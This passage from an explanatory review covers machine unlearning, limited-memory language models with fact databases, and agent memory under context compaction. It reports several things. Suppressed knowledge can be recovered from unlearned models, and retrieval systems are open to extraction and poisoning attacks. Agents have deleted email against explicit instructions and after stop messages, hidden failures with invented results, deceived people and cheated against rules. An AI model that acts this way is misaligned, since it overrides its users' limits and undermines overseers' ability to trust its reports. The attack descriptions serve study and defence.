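It is hard to tell whether a model has truly lost the forgotten facts by measuring how fast it relearns them, because nobody knows how quickly a model that had lost them would learn them. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and splitting them at random into two groups. They retrained the unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other, so any improvement had to come from facts that were still in the weights.

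They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and tried RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of 20th-century events, general exam questions and questions about hazardous science. Each test retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and examined it on 157 others. They measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

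For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 percent. This slightly overstates what survived, since guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 80 percent, a model that had lost all these facts would still have a recovery rate of 31 percent, and a rate of 88 percent would mean that about 83 percent of the knowledge had survived. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger ran RMU so hard that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25 percent, retraining still recovered many of the dates.

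The exception was a set of random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning. After unlearning by gradient ascent or by training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining, so very little seems to have survived. But RMU left most of the birthdays recoverable. Recently added facts may be stored more superficially in the weights than facts from the original training. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how well unlearning works.

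A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were erased either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, they compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer, rather than asking it to pick A, B, C or D as the usual exam does. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that they had answered correctly before unlearning.

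The news report describes two ways unlearning hid the answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity set off activity that disrupted the rest of the calculation. Unlearning had looked most successful in some of these models because they scored lowest on the usual exam. In other models, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and the last layers suppressed it. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough to make some of the right answers rank first again.

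*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also found that unlearned models keep the knowledge in their internal activity but suppress it in their answers. It proposes training the model against a probe, a small program that tries to read the forgotten facts from that activity, and reports that this resists retraining and other attacks better than earlier methods. But passing a probe test isn't enough by itself. Deeb and Roger point out that probes find little in models treated with RMU, yet people have still extracted the supposedly missing knowledge from them.

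### Asking in a different way

Retraining requires the weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a team from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether questions alone could recover forgotten facts. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on a standard set of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and then used four methods to make it forget two of the authors.

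The standard score for this, forget quality, measures how closely the model's behavior on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model that never saw the two authors. The score is the *p*-value of a statistical test, so 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. With only 40 questions, the test could easily miss a difference.

Gupta and colleagues then had another language model rewrite the 40 questions in eight styles and reword those that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

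| Method | Forget quality | Replies counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| AltPO (NPO plus made-up alternative answers) | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

By this measure, unlearning prevented hardly any leaks, even when forget quality was near perfect. The result is more striking because the model had only recently learned the facts, and Deeb and Roger found that erasure sometimes works in that case. Asking the original questions in seven other languages produced leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies, but Gupta and colleagues identified these by word overlap with the true answer, so the two rates aren't comparable.

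The leak rates are probably too high. As their example, Gupta and colleagues highlight a model correctly giving Kuwait City as the birthplace of one author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model that had never heard of him might guess that from his name. They compared the four methods with the model before unlearning. A model that never saw the two authors would be a better baseline, because its score would show how many "leaks" are guesses.

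The judge also made mistakes. A person checked ten replies and found the judge's verdict right for seven. One reply revealed the facts but scored just under the threshold. In two others, the judge counted an invented answer as a leak. One of these made Al-Kuwaiti's father an architect and his mother a journalist, but the model had learned that they were a florist and a game developer. The judge's scores closely followed the word overlap between replies and true answers, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because an invented answer can share most of its words with the true one.

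Ten hand-picked replies are too few to correct the table. But several of the checked replies repeated the learned answer word for word, including details that nobody could guess, so a high score on the standard measure doesn't rule out recovery. The extent of leakage in larger models is an open question.

Methods that don't change the model's weights did worse even on the standard measure. Two of them add instructions or learned signals to each prompt to steer the model away from the forgotten authors. When the number of forgotten authors rose from 2 to 20, the forget quality of these two methods fell to 0.006 or less.

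### Harmless knowledge that disappears

Changing a model's shared weights to suppress one subject can damage its knowledge of others. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for this damage. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer isn't in the forget set.

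The study tested four methods, including RMU and a version of NPO. The forget sets were small. One had 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and the other had 200 biology texts. A language model wrote harmless questions about keywords taken from these texts. For example, if a forgotten text explained which chemicals to mix to make a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Up to 75.2 percent of the answers got the lowest possible grade, 1 out of 10, usually because they were incomplete or garbled.

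Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to write questions, on any subject, that the unlearned model would fail. On these, 98.7 percent of answers got the lowest grade. That figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would run into a gap in the model's knowledge, because the researchers kept only the questions that had produced the worst answers. The 75.2 percent figure is better evidence of typical damage near the forgotten subject, because those questions were written without regard to how the unlearned model would respond. The same kinds of unlearning seem to do little harm on standard benchmarks.

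Ko and colleagues tried to repair the holes by teaching the model the missing answers, and also by repeating the whole unlearning process with those answers added to the retain set. Both approaches created new holes, and restoring harmless answers worked against removing the harmful ones.

An unlearned model can still reveal a hazardous fact to a determined attacker, and it can also garble its answer to a harmless question on a related topic. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) argues that earlier benchmarks missed both problems, and it extends a common benchmark to test for them together.

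### Honest unlearning

Ko and colleagues counted bad answers to harmless questions, while Gu and colleagues examined how a model answers questions about the subject it was supposed to forget. They call unlearning honest if the model stays as useful and honest as before on other subjects and has lost its knowledge of the forgotten one. The model must also answer that it doesn't know about the forgotten subject, and keep to that answer when someone asks again. A model that invents a replacement fact fails the test, even if the true fact is gone.

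They tested nine methods from all three families on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using questions about hazardous biology, and none met the conditions. One example concerned Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. After RMU, the model gave an invented description of the drug. After NPO, it produced a string of repeated, meaningless tokens. The garbled answer is less dangerous, because a patient who finds an old packet of Vioxx would see that something was wrong, whereas the invented description gives no sign that it is false.

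Such inventions may come from the familiar-name signal that suppresses a model's refusals. If unlearning removes or scrambles a model's knowledge of a drug but leaves the drug's name familiar, the model may answer without accurate information. Gu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

After refusal training, the model often replied "I don't know" to open questions but still picked many of the right answers on a multiple-choice test, so it still had the knowledge and its "I don't know" replies were false.

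Models treated with gradient ascent methods had learned to avoid the first four options in multiple-choice questions. This made them look surprisingly honest when the fifth option was "I don't know", but they chose it about as often when Gu and colleagues replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the options, the model treated with NPO picked "I don't know" 19 percent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from chance.

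To measure whether a refusal lasts, Gu and colleagues asked each open question and then, if the model refused, asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know. They define

two-round refusal rate = (share of questions refused at first) × (share of those refusals that the model keeps to).

The model that went through RMU and then refusal training would refuse about 634 of 1,000 questions at first. When asked again, it would keep to about 262 of those refusals, or 41 percent, which makes its two-round rate 26.2 percent. Judging by the first replies alone would make it seem more than twice as reliable as it is.

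The repair that Gu and colleagues propose, called ReVa, starts from a model that has gone through RMU or a similar method. They collect 20 questions that the model refuses and record the typical direction *r* of its activations as it does so. They then train the model to minimize the average of

‖*a*ₜ − *c* · *r*‖²

on the forget set. This is the RMU formula with the refusal direction in place of a random one, so the forgotten subject should put the model in the state that normally comes before a refusal.

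| Model | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR (a variant of RMU) | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

ReVa made refusals much more stable and took about 6 minutes of training, compared with three and a half hours for refusal training. Models with ReVa still did not refuse more than a third of the questions, and on the multiple-choice test they chose "I don't know" less than 10 percent of the time. The second round is also a weak check, since the model only has to answer yes or no, and a model that tended to say yes to everything would appear consistent.

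A more serious problem is that these models may still have the knowledge. Gu and colleagues didn't study retraining, and they judged forgetting by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which Shone and Dunlap found to be a poor guide. Deeb and Roger also recovered nearly all the knowledge that RMU, among other methods, was supposed to remove. A model treated with ReVa may therefore consistently say "I don't know" about facts that are still in its weights, which isn't honest by Gu and colleagues' own definition.

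### The right to erasure and the duty of accuracy

Unlearning can bring two requirements of European law into conflict. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people, in many circumstances, have an organization erase their personal data. Article 5 requires organizations to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that isn't. Erasing a file satisfies both. But if a developer removes Berg's diagnosis from a model and the model then generates a statement that she has multiple sclerosis, the developer has met her request for erasure by creating false data about her health.

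A complaint against OpenAI shows that such false data can arise without unlearning. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rule. The group argued that a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't excuse such an error.

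By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. noyb replied that the false information might still be in the model. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

Unlearning is poorly suited to this complaint. It needs a forget set, and the training data probably contained no document saying that Holmen had killed anyone. The model made the crime up. OpenAI could make that story less likely, but the model might then invent another. Removing the true details about his family would leave the model with less information about him, so it might invent more. Holmen needed the model to abstain when it has too little information about a person.

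For Berg, the right to erasure raises the question of what counts as erased. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in its outputs. The paper argues that lawyers and policymakers often expect unlearning to do both, and that unlearning is not a general solution to either. If a regulator decides that a recoverable diagnosis in the weights is still personal data, suppression won't be enough. The Munich court reached a similar conclusion about song lyrics when it prohibited copies in the model as well as in its answers.

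Deeb and Roger's test for erasure requires the facts that the model was supposed to forget, some for retraining and some for the exam. A company would have to keep a thousand patients' diagnoses, or give them to an auditor, to prove that it had erased them from the model, even though the patients had asked for them to be deleted. A blocklist has the same drawback on a smaller scale, because the company has to store Berg's name to recognize questions about her.

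### Whether refusal is enough

A developer might reply that this matters little in practice, because most people who ask about Berg will ask once, in plain words, and give up when the chatbot refuses. Refusal also leaves the model's other knowledge largely intact, and openly refusing is more honest than inventing a disease. Deeb and Roger partly agree. They write that removing information is "stronger than strictly required", since safety may only require that the information be hard enough to reach.

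Critics object that nobody can reliably measure how hard the knowledge is to reach. Developers can only test the attacks they know, and they have often overestimated how well their models resist. Small failure rates also add up. If a model reveals the knowledge in response to one reworded question in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 500 times has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

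A company that runs the model on its own computers can limit this by watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts. Refusal then protects Berg reasonably well against a curious neighbor, but less well against an insurer with time and money. It also works less well for hazardous knowledge, because a single successful attempt may do great harm.

If the developer publishes the weights, it can't cut off a user by closing their account. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, and in Deeb and Roger's experiments a few hundred related facts were enough to undo the hiding. So refusal and hiding protect Berg only from people who don't try to get around them. Better unlearning might protect her in the next version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

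## Keeping facts in a database instead of the weights

A language model could hold language and skills in its weights and facts in a database. Its developers might then not have to choose between leaks and false statements. A doctor does something similar when she relies on her memory for medicine and looks up each patient's medications in their files. She can correct or shred a file without forgetting how to treat patients.

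Unlike the weights, a database can also check who is asking, so Anna Berg's doctor could get her diagnosis while her insurer could not.

Most systems that look things up still store many facts in their weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a searchable database to a model that has already memorized a great deal. If the hospital deletes Berg's note from its files, the model's weights may still contain her diagnosis.

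### Learning to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep the facts out of the weights from the start. They had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small set of documents, then used these to train a smaller model that marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact has the form

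(entity, relation) → value,

for example (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. This gave a database of 54.6 million facts.

The researchers also inserted each fact into the training text as a lookup, just before the words that state it. The sentence about Napoleon's birth then contains the query, the value that the database returns, and the date itself. Training leaves the returned value out of the loss, so the model learns to write the query but not to produce the answer. The date in the sentence itself still counts toward the loss, but the model can copy it from the lookup, so memorizing it does little to reduce the loss. Goldfish loss also leaves tokens out, but it picks them without regard to meaning, and no lookup supplies them.

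When the trained model writes a query, a search program compares it with the entries in the database and inserts the value of the closest one. If no entry is similar enough, it inserts "unknown". The model then continues writing.

### Accuracy, size and cost

The final version of the paper (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) compares a limited memory model with an ordinary one trained on the same articles and with larger models from Meta. All scores are percentages. The first is the share of claims in short biographies that a trusted source supported, and the last comes from questions about obscure subjects.

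| Model | Weights | Biographies | Completing factual statements | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same, database off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Ordinary | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The small model nearly matched one 18 times its size on the first two tests and easily beat it on the third. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because its size doesn't include the database, and the database comes from Wikipedia, which the tests also draw on. About two thirds of the claims in the small model's biographies were still unsupported.

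Ordinary retrieval did better than a limited memory model on one of the three tests. With Wikipedia passages in its context window, the 355-million-weight GPT-2 completed 75.8 percent of the factual statements, compared with 58.7 percent for a limited memory model of the same design. The limited memory model scored higher on biographies (23.9 to 20.1) and obscure subjects (52.0 to 37.5). Zhao and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

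Training the 382-million-weight model took 1.72 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and marking the facts took about another 1.5 times as much. The model also generated text less than half as fast as the ordinary one.

Members of the same group at Cornell University have since built a more flexible version, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which stores snippets of text, each linked to its source document. This provides the source memory that a model's weights lack. A Co-LMLM model with 360 million weights scored 21.7 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, while an ordinary model trained on the same text scored 1.3 percent. Co-LMLM's score was higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the benchmark is meant to test what models can answer without looking anything up.

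### Deleting a fact

Developers can make a limited memory model forget a fact by deleting its entry from the database. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing 10 of the 200 invented authors in the set that Gupta and colleagues also used. Forget quality was 0.31, above the 0.05 threshold for success, and the model stayed as useful on other questions. NPO, the best of the ordinary unlearning methods they compared, reached a forget quality of 0.14 but lowered an ordinary model's usefulness score from 0.60 to 0.45.

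A high forget quality score can hide leaks, as Gupta and colleagues found. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, therefore checked deleted facts one at a time. They used the 382-million-weight model with its original database and with twelve small ones about countries, politicians and sports, most of which they had designed to make deletion difficult. For each fact, they deleted the entry and every version of it under another name, and then asked about it in six ways, with lookups on and with lookups off. They define

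*L*(*f*) = 1 if the model gives the deleted answer with lookups off, and 0 otherwise;

*R*(*f*) = 1 if it gives the answer with lookups on but not with them off, and 0 otherwise.

The average of *L* measures how much deleted information can still be recovered from the weights, and the average of *R* measures how much can be recovered from the rest of the database. In 12,228 tests covering about 2,000 facts, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights only 14 times (0.11 percent).

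More of the deleted facts came back through other entries in the database. After Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the search program found another that listed Washington, D.C. as the seat of the "Government of United States", and the model answered correctly. Deleted facts survived in 0.7 percent of tests on the original database and 13.6 percent on the databases with many such near-duplicates. The second figure includes a database about politicians on which the model got almost nothing right even before the deletions. Without that database, the figure would be about 21 percent. For direct questions about countries, it was 45.6 percent.

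The 0.11 percent figure probably understates how much the weights retain, because only exact matches counted. On one set of country facts, with lookups off, the model never completed a sentence with an exact match, but its replies contained an average of 18 percent of the words in the right answers. Zhao and colleagues' more lenient test accepts the right word anywhere among the first five, and by that measure the model completed 38.5 percent of factual statements without its database. Some of those answers must be guesses, since a sentence often gives clues to the missing word. Raeesi and Roed also only asked questions and didn't try Deeb and Roger's retraining test.

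Even so, deleting an entry seems to work far better than trying to remove a fact from an ordinary model's weights, provided someone finds every entry that reveals the fact. For Berg, those might include entries for her diagnosis, her clinic and her support group. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting entries that closely resemble the target. That would remove more of the revealing entries, but it could delete harmless facts too.

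### Lookups that fail unnoticed

The audit also showed how a deletion can produce a false statement. After the capital of the United States was deleted from another database, the closest remaining entry gave the country's largest city, so the model named New York City as the capital. Raeesi and Roed had set the search program to return the closest entry even when it was a poor match. Returning "unknown" would be safer, but Zhao and colleagues hadn't trained the model to handle that reply, so it might still invent an answer.

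A model can also ignore what it finds. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model writing a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura looked up the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, but the model wrote "2013" anyway. Readers can spot this in the record of lookups but not from the biography alone.

Lookup errors are common enough to matter. When Zhao and colleagues checked 50 lookups by hand, 64 percent were exact matches. The database had no entry for another 10 percent, and most of the rest failed because the query was ambiguous or the sentence gave too little context. In the newer version, most wrong answers about obscure subjects came from retrieving the wrong snippet. The model also sometimes skipped the lookup, and forcing it to do one raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

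Unlike a model with limited memory, a database can in principle record exactly which facts it contains. But a search that accepts near matches reintroduces some of the false positives that an exact record should prevent.

### When the database and the weights disagree

Suppose a hospital corrects a drug dose in its files, but the model memorized the old dose in training. Experiments that gave models a passage contradicting what they had memorized have produced very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that in one experiment, where researchers had only swapped a name in the passage, models kept to their memorized answer 47 percent of the time. In another, where the passage was a fluent text arguing for the different answer, models followed it 96 percent of the time. How well someone writes a correction may therefore affect whether the model uses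 it.

*Task Matters* (2025) tested how conflicts between supplied text and a model's memorized knowledge affect different kinds of task. All the models did worse when the right response contradicted what they had memorized, except on tasks that required no knowledge. When the task called for the model's own knowledge, more plausible contradictory passages hurt performance more. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a case in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on such tasks fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when the experimenters supplied plausible but conflicting text.

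Developers can't easily fix this by adjusting the model's internals. Some parts of a model seem to steer it toward the passage and others toward the memorized answer, but *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes research in which these parts switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

A limited memory model should conflict with the database less often, because it has memorized fewer facts that could contradict it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing facts in a database and asking questions that required several lookups. The model gave the answer that followed from the changed facts 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for the best rival method. But they had trained it on more than 5,000 similar questions, and the rival method used a different model.

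A limited memory model that follows its files is less likely to catch errors in them, because it has little memorized knowledge to check them against. A model that has memorized the right drug dose, for example, has some chance of rejecting a wrong one in the files.

### Stealing and planting facts

Moving facts into a database gives attackers another target. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests attacks that use queries designed to make a system reveal its stored documents. A successful attacker gets Berg's note word for word. Permission checks on each entry prevent this only if they run before the text reaches the model, since a model can reveal anything in its context window.

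An attacker can also plant false entries. In the PoisonedRAG attack, one part of each planted passage resembles the expected question, so that the search program will find it, and another leads the model to the false answer. *TRIS* (2026) reports that five such passages per question succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a system that answers "syphilis" when the right answer is AIDS. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one document. The document contains a plain false statement rather than an instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions could miss it.

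These attacks targeted ordinary retrieval, but a limited memory model may be at least as vulnerable, because its training rewards copying whatever the database returns. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists defenses such as tracking where each entry came from and filtering suspicious passages before the model reads them. Once someone finds a false entry, they can delete it.

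### Knowledge that won't fit in a database

Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of facts moved out of a smaller model, starting with those hardest for an ordinary model to learn. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose with each increase, from 10.1 percent with no facts moved to 26.1 percent with half of them moved and 30.6 percent with all of them moved.

But much knowledge doesn't have the form of an entity, a relation and a value. A doctor needs to know that Huntington's disease is inherited before she thinks to look up a patient's father, and a model without such background would have no basis for choosing what to search for. Karpathy's cognitive core keeps some knowledge for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues say they don't yet have a good way to separate broader knowledge from language skill. Their general language tests showed no harm from moving facts out, but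 could hardly have detected any, because both models scored not far above the 30.7 percent expected from guessing. The limited memory model scored 37.8 percent and the ordinary one 37.7.

This limits what deletion can achieve. Berg's diagnosis fits in a single database entry, but the know-how for making a biological weapon is largely methods and judgment, which a model would learn in its weights along with the rest of biology. The design also does little to protect copyrighted text, because training leaves only the looked-up values out of the loss. A limited memory model that saw thousands of copies of "Atemlos" could still memorize the lyrics.

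## What an AI agent should remember of its own actions and its users

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send email. Much of what it needs to remember comes from its weeks of work rather than its training text, including what it did, what it read, and what its user told it to do or leave alone. Another program has to store these events, and developers can choose how much to keep.

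### One instruction in four kinds of memory

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy her inbox and adds, "Ask me before deleting anything."

A complete log keeps that sentence word for word, along with every command the agent ran and every result. But a log of several months won't fit in the context window, so a search program has to pick out the relevant parts. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design that retrieves the past tasks most similar to the new one. If the user later asks the agent to free up storage, the search may miss her instruction about deleting, and the agent could delete mail without seeing the instruction.

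Compaction replaces the working history with a shorter summary when the context window is nearly full. The model usually writes this summary itself and continues from it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information discarded by compaction no longer reaches the model in later steps. An instruction therefore survives only if the summary restates it. Each later summary draws on the one before, so a single omission is enough to lose the instruction.

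In a memory store that decays with time, items fade unless they are used again. If an item's strength fell as *t*^(−0.5), where *t* is its age in days, an instruction given 100 days ago and not mentioned since would have a tenth of the strength it had after one day. A user has no reason to repeat an instruction that the agent is already following, so the program would have to count each time the agent follows it as a use to keep it from fading.

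An agent with no memory between sessions loses the instruction when the session ends, so the user has to repeat it in the next one. This is a nuisance, but she can plan for it. If the agent's memory is compacted or slowly decays, she may not find out that the instruction is gone until the agent deletes something.

### Two arguments about forgetting

In January 2025, when few agents could record what they had done, the computer scientist Chad DeChant warned about giving them episodic memory, the memory of particular events. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, lists four risks: deception, unwanted retention of what the agent has seen, unpredictable behavior, and better awareness of its own situation. Three of them support an argument for forgetting:

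1. To keep up a deception for weeks, an agent has to remember what it did and what it told people about it.
2. To learn the pattern of safety audits, it has to remember many of them. To build a profile of its user, it has to combine remarks from many conversations.
3. An agent that loses its record of past events can't reliably do these things.
4. Forgetting therefore makes an agent safer in these respects.

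The argument against forgetting starts from what people need in order to supervise an agent:

1. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so people depend on its account of its work.
2. The limits that a user sets along the way may exist only in the agent's memory.
3. An agent that forgets can lose both the events and the limits.
4. Forgetting therefore makes an agent harder to hold to account and more likely to overstep.

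The evidence for the first argument is thin. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad gives a model space to think, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-term memory. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents that couldn't download a file often hid the failure and made up a result, which doesn't require long-term memory. *AgentDecept* (2026) compared nine models' reports with evidence of what they had done, and found that longer runs did not consistently involve more deception. Forgetting might still hinder a plot that lasts months, but these experiments didn't test that.

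The remaining risk DeChant describes is unpredictability, which comes from agents using old events as models for new ones. A household robot that once saw its owner fetch sugar from a neighbor might enter the neighbor's apartment to do the same, without understanding that the owner had asked first.

He also sees benefits. A good memory would let people monitor an agent, check that nobody was misusing it, and explain why it acted as it did. He therefore doesn't recommend that agents forget, and instead proposes four principles for their memories:

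- People should be able to read them, or at least question them reliably.
- Users should be able to add and delete them.
- Their format should let users detach them from the rest of the system, because nobody can yet reliably remove information from a model's weights.
- The agent itself should not be able to edit them. If its reward depended on a report drawn from memory, it could earn more by changing the memory than by doing better work.

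DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users edit an agent's memories and keeping those memories intact. The tension is greatest when the user is the person under suspicion. If a government wants to inspect the agent's memory for signs of misuse, a user with full control can delete the evidence.

### Summer Yue's inbox

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, described on X how an agent had lost an instruction much like the one about deleting. In her post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, she says she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." According to Goldman (2026) in *Fortune*, this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost the instruction in the process.

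The agent began deleting mail. Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer. Reports of how much it deleted range from more than 200 emails, in TechBriefly (2026), to the entire inbox, in *Fortune*. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) makes clear that the explanation rests on Yue's own account, and she wasn't certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed something. The lost instruction may explain why the deletions started, but not why they continued after she told the agent to stop, since she sent those messages after the compaction.

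TechBriefly adds that the agent then admitted the violation and wrote a rule into its memory against making bulk changes to email without approval. The rule is sensible, but adding it this way breaks DeChant's fourth principle, because an agent that can add a rule to its memory may also be able to change or remove one. It would be safer for the user to write the rule in a file that the agent can read but not edit.

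### What summaries leave out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a similar situation under controlled conditions. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told to. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it, and the agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that didn't approve any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before this compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted mail afterwards in 30.

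The agent deleted mail in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37 percent). When the experimenters restated the instruction after the same compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 sessions instead of 30. Losing the instruction was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail, which might mislead an agent even if it were reminded of the rule.

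Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern with seven models in 1,323 episodes. Violations rose from 0 to 30 percent after compaction. They stayed at 0 when the summary kept the rule and reached 38 percent when it didn't.

How often summaries lose an instruction depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and work histories, and the summaries kept an average of 17 percent of them. A program that kept only the five most recent turns, the study's closest equivalent to a memory that drops old items, lost almost all the instructions given at the start. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real coding sessions and found that 81 percent of 269 user instructions survived the next compaction. Real instructions usually relate to the work at hand, whereas Wang and colleagues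 put theirs into mostly unrelated text and relied mainly on open models to summarize it.

The 81 percent average covers large differences between kinds of instruction. Summaries lost 6.2 percent of instructions about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. "Ask me before deleting anything" is the kind of instruction that summaries often lose. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs such rules "only to continue correctly". An agent can also check its files to work out what it was building, but a rule may exist only in the conversation.

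Losses accumulate over a long job. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. If every summary had kept each remaining rule with the 69 percent chance seen the first time, only

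0.69¹⁰ ≈ 2.5 percent

of the rules would have survived ten compactions. In fact about 36 percent did, probably because the models differed so much. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. A better model can evidently lose far less, but even the best of these lost some.

A developer who looked only at task scores would probably not notice the loss. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted regularly, scores barely changed when compaction came earlier and more often. Losing the rules didn't cause the agents to start cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have contributed to the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

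Storing the rules separately from the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction to a list, and attach the list to every summary. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of the instructions. They also tested whether a model could choose an action that followed an instruction over one that broke it. With only the summary, the model chose correctly about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would score 50 percent. With the list, it chose correctly at least 93 percent of the time. In Chen's experiments, pinning the rule in the context in this way brought violations back to zero.

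### Agents' reports and the logs

An agent that forgets its actions can't report them, but it doesn't follow that one that remembers them will report them accurately. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied this in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. For each session they compared the plan that the agent had stated, the log of what it did, and its final report. They define

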